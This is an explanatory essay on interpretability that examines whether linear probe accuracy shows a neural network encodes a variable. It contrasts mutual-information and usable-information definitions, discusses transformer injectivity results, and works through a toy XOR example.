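# Whether linear decodability shows that a network encodes a variable

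## What a probe measures and what "encodes" can mean

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one word of it, is that layer's *representation*. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance, because training adjusts the network only to do well at its task. To learn what a layer has to do with grammar, for example, researchers need a way to connect its numbers to a variable that people already understand.

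A *linear probe* is a small, very commonly used classifier that predicts a chosen variable from a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant. If its predictions are right on examples that weren't used to fit it, the variable is *linearly decodable* from the layer, and researchers commonly say that the network "encodes" it. They disagree about whether that conclusion is justified. Some argue that the information would be in the layer whatever the network had learned, so finding it there is not a discovery. Others think the discovery is how easily a simple classifier can extract it. Others accept the conclusion only after controls have separated the network's contribution from what the probe itself learned, and some reserve "encodes" for variables that the network's later computation depends on.

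### How a probing study runs

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, picks a layer and a variable, and gathers inputs for which she knows the variable's value. She runs each input through the network and records the representation at the chosen layer with that value as its label. She then trains the probe on some of these pairs and scores it on the rest. Training the probe does not change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model.

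Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the type of probe, and the probe's training data. He imagines a study that reports a score of 87.8, which we can't call high or low without something to compare it with.

The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using only that word's vector. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love is blind". *Love* is a noun here but can also be a verb, so a probe can tag it reliably only if the word's vector contains information about the surrounding words.

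With h for the vector, the linear probe is

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per tag, and b holds one constant per tag. To score a tag, the probe multiplies the activations in h by the weights in that tag's row, sums the results, and adds the tag's constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one without changing their order, so the probe predicts the tag with the highest score. For a yes-or-no variable, the probe only needs to check whether a single weighted sum is above a threshold. Such a probe can classify every vector correctly only if a flat surface separates the "yes" vectors from the "no" vectors.

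A multilayer probe puts a small network of its own in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it is

p(y | h) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. That step lets the probe draw curved or bent boundaries. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried both kinds on a tagging task with 45 tags, and the difference was tiny: 97.2 percent of words right for the linear probe, 97.3 for the probe with one hidden layer. Whether the more flexible probe is the better instrument or the worse one is a long-running dispute, since a flexible probe may work out the tags for itself.

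A few models and datasets recur in the classic experiments. ELMo, the network that Hewitt and Liang probed, is a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent layers to give each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. BERT, from later the same year, does the same with the transformer architecture, which today's large language models also use. The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, much of it from newspapers, in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word and the grammatical structure of every sentence. Dependency labels name the relation between a word and the word it depends on grammatically. For example, *love* is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". Researchers still probe newer models for parts of speech and dependency relations. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning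 from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for both at 19 points in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the intermediate versions.

### Where the practice came from

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, three papers applied it to representations inside larger systems, each for a different reason.

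Older machine translation systems had grammar built in, whereas neural ones mapped each sentence directly to its translation. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained classifiers on a neural translator's hidden states to test whether it had learned the grammar of the source language as a by-product.

Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, tested whether a single vector for a sentence captures who did what to whom. They generated sentences containing the word *school*. In some the school acts, and in others something happens to it. For each of three ways of making sentence vectors, they trained a logistic regression (the linear probe for a yes-or-no variable) on 1,000 sentences to tell the two cases apart, and tested it on 500. Two of the methods average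 the word vectors, which discards word order, and the probe scored 48.0 and 48.6 percent on them, no better than guessing. It scored 91.2 percent on vectors from Skip-Thought, a method that retains word order. All three kinds of vector allowed perfect detection of whether the word *school* occurred. The result is modest, and the researchers point out that a simple rule about word order could solve sentences this plain. But it shows a probe meeting a minimum requirement for a measuring tool, since its score tracked a known difference between representations.

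Ettinger and colleagues noted that their method resembles neuroscience work that decodes patterns of brain activity. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018), which extends their method, cites multivariate pattern analysis as its inspiration. That technique tests whether neural recordings encode information by checking whether a classifier can succeed at a task using them. Brain researchers were therefore already familiar with the step from "a classifier can read it" to "the system encodes it" when language model researchers adopted it.

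Alain and Bengio studied image recognition, and the variable they probed for was the image's category, which the network had been trained to predict. In ResNet-50, a deep network that classifies photographs, a linear probe on the raw input got 99 percent of the validation images wrong. The error fell at almost every block, reaching 31 percent at the last. Deeper layers made the categories easier to separate with a flat surface, although training directly rewarded this only at the end of the network.

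### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Much of the later argument concerns how much information a representation contains about a variable, a quantity that information theory defines exactly. Z denotes the variable and R denotes the representation, whose value on a particular input is the vector h.

The *entropy* of Z is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks at the network:

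H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values z, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Forty-five equally common tags would have log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, and real tags have less because some are far more common than others. The *conditional entropy* H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. *Mutual information* is the difference:

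I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

The mutual information between the representation and the variable Z is zero if the representation gives no information about Z, and it equals H(Z) if the representation fully determines Z. The definition assumes an ideal reader who knows the true probability of every label given every vector.

No actual probe is such a reader. A probe supplies its own estimate q(z | h), and its *cross-entropy* measures how costly the errors in that estimate are:

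H_q(Z | R) = −average of log₂ q(z | h) over inputs, with z the true label

A probe's cross-entropy loss on an example is 0.15 bits if it gives the true label a probability of 0.9, one bit if the probability is 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01. Training a probe usually means minimizing this loss on the training data.

The cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative. It follows, as Pimentel and colleagues set out, that

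I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | R)

Suppose a yes-or-no variable is evenly balanced, so its entropy is one bit, and a probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on new data. Then, apart from sampling error, the representation carries at least 0.7 bits about the variable. If another probe does no better than guessing, with a cross-entropy of one bit, the inequality shows only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true. A probe's success is therefore evidence that the information is present, but its failure may only mean that the probe is weak. Early papers were less careful about this. For example, Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who took low accuracy to suggest that the information is not represented.

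### Present, accessible, used

The word "encodes" can mean at least three things. A variable is *present* in a layer if the activations determine it, so that a decoder of unlimited complexity could recover it exactly. If the activations determine it only partly, mutual information measures how much information they carry about it. A variable is *accessible* if a simple decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract it. It is *used* if the network's later computation depends on it.

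A variable can be present in a representation but hardly accessible. For example, the product of two large primes determines both of them, but no fast method is known for recovering them on an ordinary computer. A variable can also be accessible without being used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A variable must be at least partly present to be used, since a later layer cannot depend on information its input does not carry. But it need not be *linearly* accessible, because the later layers are nonlinear and may use a variable that no weighted sum would reveal.

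Researchers have offered probing results as evidence for each of the three meanings. Alain and Bengio framed their question as whether information about some factor is present in a part of the model, although they measured linear separability and stressed that computational convenience matters as well as information. Ettinger and colleagues already distinguished how much information a vector covers from how accessible it is. Belinkov cites later work by Conneau and colleagues, who infer from a successful classifier that the network stores "readable" information about tense, a claim about accessibility. He also cites Hupkes and colleagues for the idea that a linear probe picks out features the network uses, while a more complex probe might pick out features it does not use.

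Usage is still unsettled. Barez and colleagues say that probing can properly be used to establish that information about a property P is present, which they gloss as "P is encoded", but not that the model uses P. In the same survey, they warn that a complex probe may show only that a property can be computed from a representation, not that the representation encodes it in any meaningful sense. In that warning, "encodes" must mean something stricter than "present", most naturally "accessible".

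Papers often move from "decodable" to "encoded" in a single sentence. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming problems to a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and recorded a hidden state at the last word-piece of each prompt, before the model had written any code. A linear probe then predicted from that state whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 88 percent of the time. Di Cicco concludes that the hidden state "encodes information" about the correctness of the coming code. If "encodes" means accessible, the result supports this conclusion for that model and those problems. The experiment did not test whether the model uses the information when it writes the code.

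*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the difference matters. The study followed Pythia-6.9B through its training on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word is *are*, not the tempting *is*. By step 512, about 0.4 percent of the way through training, a linear probe on the final hidden state could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, but the model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. Probes on the words of the prompt alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so the first probe was not simply picking up surface cues or fitting noise.

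Both readers in this comparison are linear. The model scores each candidate word by multiplying the hidden state h by that word's own vector of output weights w, so its preference for *are* over *is* depends on

h · (w_are − w_is)

The probe, by contrast, gets its direction from the labels. Early in training, the hidden states differ by number along a direction that does not yet match the difference between the two output vectors. He and colleagues call the information "available" at this stage but not yet "natively expressed", and they also say that the hidden states encode it. They are right if "encode" means that the information is accessible. But if it means that the model uses the information, the model did not yet encode number for choosing this verb, though it may have used the same information to score other words.

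### A toy network

Real networks are too large for anyone to check every claim about them by hand, so a very small one is useful. Its input is two bits, a and b, each the result of an independent fair coin toss. The first layer holds the pair (a, b). The second layer holds three numbers, (a, b, ab), where ab is the product and equals 1 only if both bits are 1. The variable of interest is whether a differs from b, which logicians call *exclusive or*, or XOR. There are only four possible inputs, each with probability one quarter:

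| a | b | First layer | Second layer | a differs from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Nobody trained this network, and none of the numbers in either layer is the XOR. The example also doesn't specify what a further layer might compute from the second layer's three numbers.

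## The argument that an invertible layer already contains the answer

Neither layer of the toy network has the XOR among its numbers, but anyone can compute it from either layer's numbers. Pimentel and colleagues argue more generally that if a network never gives two different inputs the same representation, the representation keeps all the information the input had about every variable. A probe's success then can't count as a discovery that the information is present, because the one-to-one mapping already guarantees that it is.

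### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Researchers often describe probing informally as a way to measure how much information a representation contains about some property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally. They want to measure the mutual information I(Z; R), and they treat a probe as a tool for estimating it.

The mutual information is fixed for a given layer and variable, and every probe gives a lower bound on it, H(Z) − H_q(Z | R). Suppose the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.6 bits, and on new data a linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits and a multilayer probe 0.3. Their bounds are then 3.1 and 3.3 bits. Both are correct, but the second is closer to the true value. A researcher who wants to know the mutual information should therefore use the best-performing probe she can train, however complex it is. This contradicted the usual advice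 to keep probes simple.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Learning the task from the representations means approximating p(z | h), the true probability of each tag given each vector. If the vectors carried no information about the tags, no probe, however powerful, could get its expected cross-entropy on new data below H(Z), the entropy of the tags. So if a probe has really learned the task, the vectors must contain information about the tags.

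The reasoning is sound, but it answers Hewitt and Liang only if "encodes" means that the information is *present*. Their question also makes sense as one about accessibility, or how much of the computation needed to find the tag was done by the network rather than the probe. Mutual information can't answer that question because its definition puts no limit on the computation used to extract the tag.

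### The theorem

The main result rests on the *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory. For any function c,

I(Z; R) ≥ I(Z; c(R))

Since c(R) can be computed from R, knowing both tells us no more about Z than knowing R alone, so H(Z | R) = H(Z | R, c(R)). Extra knowledge cannot raise average uncertainty, so H(Z | R, c(R)) ≤ H(Z | c(R)). Subtracting both sides from H(Z) gives the inequality I(Z; c(R)) ≤ I(Z; R), which means that processing R cannot add information about Z.

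Now let S be a sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that BERT produces for it. The theorem takes four steps:

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; BERT(S)).
2. Assume that BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences. (Mathematicians call such a function *injective*.) Then one could in principle write down a table of all sentences and their vectors and read it backwards. This gives an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that turns the vectors back into the sentence.
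3. Applying the inverse is also a way of processing data, so I(Z; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))).
4. But BERT⁻¹(BERT(S)) is just S, so the right-hand side is I(Z; S).

Together these give

I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z; S)

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle term must equal them too, which means BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about Z as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that each word vector is unique across all sentences and positions. On that assumption, the vector for one word is enough to recover the whole sentence around it.

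In the toy network, the XOR is 1 for two of the four equally likely inputs, so its entropy is one bit. The first layer, (a, b), determines the XOR, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The second layer, (a, b, ab), is also invertible, since dropping the third number gives back the input, so it also carries one bit about the XOR. The product ab adds no information because a and b already determine it.

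The proof does not depend on grammar, on training, or on Z being a sensible variable. Z could be whether the number of letters in the sentence is prime. A network with random weights passes the test as well as a trained one does, provided that it is injective, and so does the raw text. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues call their own theorem cynical. On their definition, looking for syntax in a sentence's vectors makes no sense, because the answer is known in advance.

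The inequality also applies from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio's linear probes did better in deeper layers of ResNet-50 because the form of the information about an image's category changed. The amount of information cannot have increased, since each block uses only the output of the block before it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that untrained networks pass even a more demanding kind of test. One task was to complete sentences about two people. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, "Kristi gave it to" should lead to "Juana". The researchers wrote a simple algorithm for the task, with one inner variable that records the order of the names. They then trained a flexible nonlinear map to locate that variable in a network's activations, swapped its value between inputs, and checked whether the output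 changed as the algorithm predicts. In Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, it did so 100 percent of the time. However, the map failed to generalize to test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so its success must have depended partly on memorizing particular names.

### Do different inputs really get different vectors?

The argument so far depends on the uniqueness assumption. Pimentel and colleagues call it mild, arguing that all possible sentences can be put in a numbered list, whereas there are too many vectors of real numbers to list. They note that even if BERT's vectors were drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of ever drawing the same one twice would be zero.

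This shows that there is enough room for every sentence to have its own vector, but not that a network uses that room. A network whose weights are all zero has the same possible inputs and the same vector space, yet it maps every sentence to the same vector. Parts of a transformer also routinely merge vectors. *Layer normalization*, for instance, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and rescales the result, so a vector and its double come out practically identical. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) resolves the apparent conflict by distinguishing all the inputs that a language model's parts could be given from the restricted set they actually receive. Language models are invertible only over the restricted set.

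Five years after the original argument, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gave a proof for a different kind of model, the decoder-only transformer. These are the left-to-right models behind most chatbots, and they read text as a sequence of words and word-pieces called *tokens*. The theorem is that, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same vector at their last token, either when training starts or after any finite number of training steps.

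The proof considers two prompts s and s′ and the squared distance between their last-token vectors, as a function of all the network's weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when d(θ) = 0. Every operation in the network is *real-analytic* (smooth in a strong sense), so d is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A single setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ therefore rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for instance, they make the last position attend almost entirely to that token. Training begins from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, so the probability that they land in a set with no volume is zero. A finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow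 only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. A step of gradient descent cannot squash a region that has volume into one that has none, so training does not produce collisions either.

They also looked for collisions in six real language models, comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs per model. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It starts at the first token, tries candidates from the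 vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector, and moves on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. SIPIT requires the vectors at every position. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's output. If the extension is right, even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words are enough to identify the prompt.

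### Where the assumption fails

The theorem does not cover BERT, which uses context from both directions, and the assumption that Pimentel and colleagues made is false as stated for left-to-right models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that each vector in such a model depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The vector for *love* is therefore the same in "love is blind" as in "love your neighbour", so no probe could use it to distinguish the noun from the verb. The full set of vectors still identifies the text, as does the last vector alone. But the vector for a word in the middle of a sentence can lack the information that a study probes for.

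Computers also round each activation to a fixed number of bits instead of storing an exact real number, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per entry. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so choosing 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000. There are therefore more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Almost all prompts of that length are gibberish that nobody would type, so this alone weakens the argument only slightly.

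Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested whether rounding activations makes the vectors for different texts collide. He recorded the last-token vectors of several Llama and Qwen models on 100,000 passages from film reviews and web pages. He found no collisions at the models' normal precision or after rounding each activation to 8 bits. At 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights rather than the activations. He also notes that the guarantee about training assumes exact arithmetic and smooth updates, so it doesn't cover common practices such as clipping large gradients or training at low precision.

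*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final vectors of two sequences that differ only by a repetition of the last token become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Eventually the gap is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. A variable that depends on exactly how many times a word is repeated at the end of a very long text may therefore be absent in practice, even though invertibility guarantees that it is present in exact arithmetic.

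Averaging can lose information too. BERT splits some words into several pieces, and Pimentel and colleagues averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word. Different sets of vectors can have the same average, so their theorem doesn't automatically apply to the vectors they probed. In Ettinger and colleagues' experiment with the word *school*, the probe performed at chance on averaged vectors because averaging had removed the word order. Whether the vectors contained the information was an open question in that study, and the probe helped to answer it.

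A layer that discards part of its input may keep only some of the information about a variable. If the toy network had a third layer that kept only the product ab, a value of 1 would mean that a and b are equal. With a value of 0, which occurs three times out of four, they would differ with probability 2/3. The conditional entropy of the XOR is 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits, so the layer carries only 0.31 bits about the XOR. Neither a probe nor a later layer could recover the rest from that output alone.

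These exceptions are narrow. The evidence supports the assumption well for the last-token vector of a modern language model given a prompt of ordinary length. If the model in Di Cicco's study is injective, for instance, the vector he probed contains exactly as much information about whether the code will pass its tests as the text of the programming problem.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing, and that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation. The first claim follows, within the limits above, but the second is harder to accept. If every such network, trained or not, contains every variable that the prompt determines, we learn nothing new about whether a variable is present when a probe succeeds. More usefully, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats hidden states as a lossless copy of the user's input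 and examines how the recoverable information relates to the directions that the model uses for prediction.

### Control functions and the gain

Since the theorem fixes the total in advance, Pimentel and colleagues measure a difference instead: how much more information does a word's vector carry than some simpler description of the word? They call the simplification a *control function*, adapting the idea from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, whose design they criticize. Their control functions remove the context. The function first recovers the word from its vector, which the uniqueness assumption makes possible, and then looks up a fixed vector for that word that is the same in every sentence. The *gain* is the information lost by doing so:

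G = I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R)) = H(Z | c(R)) − H(Z | R)

By the data-processing inequality, the gain is never negative.

With perfect probes, the contextual vector is equivalent to the whole sentence S, and the fixed vector is equivalent to the word itself, W, as long as each word has its own vector. The gain is then I(Z; S | W), the number of bits that the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. Perfect probes would therefore measure how ambiguous words are in English or Korean, and the result would be the same for BERT as for any other injective network.

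Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain anyway, for a version of BERT trained on many languages. They used annotated text in eleven languages, including Basque and Urdu, and two kinds of fixed vector. The stronger kind came from fastText, which learns one vector per word from large amounts of text. The weaker kind was a *one-hot* vector, which identifies the word but carries no information about similar words. In keeping with their argument for strong probes, they trained 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

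On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. On dependency labels, which rely more on context, it beat fastText in all eleven, but in five languages the gain was less than 5 percent of the labels' entropy. The table shows results for six of the languages, in bits.

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Left over with BERT | Left over with fastText | Estimated gain, tags | Estimated gain, dependency labels |
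|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

BERT's gain over fastText in English is 4.4 percent of the entropy for part-of-speech tags and 12.2 percent for dependency labels, the latter being the largest gain for any language in that comparison. BERT did better than one-hot vectors in every comparison, by between 0.22 and 0.99 bits on the tags. Pimentel and colleagues infer that most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a network gets from context. This warning is useful because many early probing studies relied on the task.

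### Why some of the estimates are negative

A negative gain is impossible, yet the estimates for Basque, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil, Telugu and Turkish are all below zero. The reason is that each estimate subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each cross-entropy includes that probe's own penalty for getting the probabilities wrong:

estimated gain = true gain + penalty of the fastText probe − penalty of the BERT probe

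The estimate falls below zero when the BERT probe's penalty exceeds the other probe's by more than the true gain. For Turkish, the difference between the penalties must be at least 0.13 bits. If the uniqueness assumption holds, BERT's vector contains all the information in the fastText vector, but the probe has only a limited number of examples from which to learn how to extract it.

The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, since Finnish had about 163,000 training words and a negative estimate, while Marathi had about 3,000 and a positive one. Another part is probably how little context could add. Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much uncertainty about the tag remains once the word is known, and got 0.06 bits for Finnish and 0.08 for Turkish, compared with 0.26 for English and 0.48 for Marathi. Their method tends to underestimate these figures. But if they are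 roughly right, a slightly worse probe was enough to push the estimates for Finnish and Turkish below zero.

The same error affects the positive estimates. In Korean, the estimated gain of 0.27 bits is larger than the 0.14 bits of uncertainty that supposedly remain once the word is known. Either the second figure is much too low, or part of the "gain" is the fastText probe's penalty. So the experiment measured a mixture of how much information the vectors contain and how hard it was for a particular kind of probe to learn to extract it.

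### Decodable by some function, but which?

The inverse in the proof is a table of every possible sentence. The theorem guarantees that this table exists, but not that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time or learn it from data, and certainly not that it is linear. The theorem would also hold for a network that encrypted its input, since encrypting with a fixed key also gives every sentence its own code.

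The first layer of the toy network contains the full bit of information about the XOR of a and b, but no linear probe can read it. A linear probe gives each input a score of w₁a + w₂b + k, where k is a constant. To read the XOR, it would need to score (0, 1) and (1, 0) above a threshold and (0, 0) and (1, 1) below it, so the first pair's scores would have a larger sum than the second pair's. This is impossible because both pairs' scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2k.

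The same point applies to real networks. One could build a very good part-of-speech probe by using SIPIT to recover the text from a layer and running an ordinary tagging program on it. The theory implies that this should also work on a network with random weights. All the knowledge of grammar would be in the tagging program, so the probe's score would not show what the network had learned. This is no objection if encoding is defined as mutual information, because the information was present, but it gives most people who ask what a network encodes a reason to want a different definition.

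Pimentel and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang's work can also be read as showing that BERT makes the syntax in a sentence easier to extract, and they say that many researchers who prefer simple probes have had this in mind. But they object that nobody had properly defined "easier". Counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. They urge researchers to stop arguing about the size of probes and define ease of extraction instead. They knew of one possible attempt, a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues had published the same year, which counts only the information that a stated family of predictors can use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) adds that the original argument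 applies in practice only to a probe that matches the true probabilities, and proposes a measure for limited data that does not obey the data-processing inequality.

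## The view that encoding means being readable by a limited reader

Pimentel and colleagues asked for a definition of "easy to extract". One answer is to specify in advance what a reader may do, and count a variable as encoded in a layer if a reader within those limits can extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrated the idea with a lion, shown as a photograph and as a hex dump, the long list of codes that makes up an image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. A linear probe is a very limited reader, since it can only take weighted sums and add constants. People who hold this view need a reason for choosing that reader over others.

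### What the next layer can read in one step

The best reason comes from the way networks are built. A typical neuron in the next layer multiplies the activations in h by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU:

output = ReLU(w · h + b)

The part in brackets is exactly what a linear probe computes for a yes-or-no variable. If a linear probe can read a variable from h, then some choice of weights would let a neuron in the next layer respond to it directly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and add that the next layer could not select a nonlinearly represented feature in a single step. Alain and Bengio, often cited for linear probes, observed more narrowly that the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the representation just before it towards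 linear separability.

The argument supports the claim that a variable is accessible to the next layer, but it leaves open whether that layer uses the variable, which depends on the layer's actual weights. In the Pythia study by He and colleagues, a probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural long before the model's output weights matched the direction the probe read.

This view also needs a stricter sense of "readable" than most probing studies test. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that even when a flat surface separates a feature's positive and negative cases, a network may not easily make use of the feature. In the first layer of the toy network, (a, b), for example, the sum a + b is above 0.5 exactly when at least one bit is 1, and below 1.5 exactly when the bits are not both 1, so a linear probe can read both "at least one" and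 "not both" perfectly. But no linear probe on this layer can read "at least one and not both", which is the XOR. If the layer held the two answers as zeros and ones, a single neuron could compute the XOR by adding them and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. The paper therefore uses a stricter definition, which requires a weighted sum to come close to the feature's actual value for every input.

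### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea of a limited reader in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that the reader may choose from. The linear probes of the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, are one such family. The reader must always be able to ignore the representation and give the same probabilities for every input, which a linear probe does when W is all zeros.

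The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach, or can get arbitrarily close to:

H_V(Z | R) = lowest average of −log₂ q(z | h) over all q in V

H_V(Z) is the same quantity for a reader who never sees the representation. The *usable information*, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

The arrow marks direction, which matters because a limited reader may be able to compute Z from R but not R from Z. For example, it may be able to multiply two large primes but not factor their product.

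For a linear probe, H_V(Z) equals the ordinary entropy H(Z), because the constants in b can match the frequencies of the labels. The usable information is then H(Z) minus the best linear probe's cross-entropy, which is the same number that Pimentel and colleagues treat as a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose again that a linear probe yields 3.1 bits about part-of-speech tags and a multilayer probe yields 3.3. For Pimentel and colleagues, 3.1 is the worse estimate of the mutual information, whereas for Xu and colleagues, if each probe is the best in its family, 3.1 is the information usable by linear probes and 3.3 is the information usable by multilayer probes.

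If V contains every possible predictor, it contains the one that gives the true probabilities, so H_V(Z | R) reduces to the conditional entropy H(Z | R), and usable information reduces to mutual information.

The other case is a numerical variable, such as a word's depth in a sentence's grammatical tree. Let the reader make a linear prediction and surround it with a bell curve whose variance is fixed at ½. The negative natural logarithm of that curve's height at the true value z is

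(z − prediction)² + a constant

so the best reader is ordinary least-squares regression. Without the representation, the best prediction is the average of Z, and the expected squared error is the variance of Z. With the representation, it is the variance that the regression fails to explain. The constant cancels when we subtract, leaving

I_V(R → Z) = R² × Var(Z)

Here R² is the share of variance explained, and the R does not stand for the representation. If Z has a variance of 4 and the regression leaves 1 unexplained, R² is 0.75 and the usable information is 3, in natural-log units. A researcher who reports R² for a linear regression has in effect reported usable information on another scale.

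Restricting the reader also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many entries, but for a linear family with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that halves whenever the number of examples quadruples.

### How computation can create usable information

Suppose an army intercepts encrypted messages about its opponent's plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But Xu and colleagues observe that if V is a family of ordinary language-processing programs, those programs can predict almost nothing about the plans from the encrypted text and a good deal from the decrypted text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though, by the data-processing inequality, no processing can add mutual information.

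The inequality holds for an unlimited reader because anyone who can use c(R) can also use R by computing c first. A limited reader may not be able to do that, because the combined predictor "apply c, then q" can lie outside V even if q lies inside it. V-information therefore need not satisfy the inequality. The deeper layers of ResNet-50, for example, increased the linearly usable information about the image's category.

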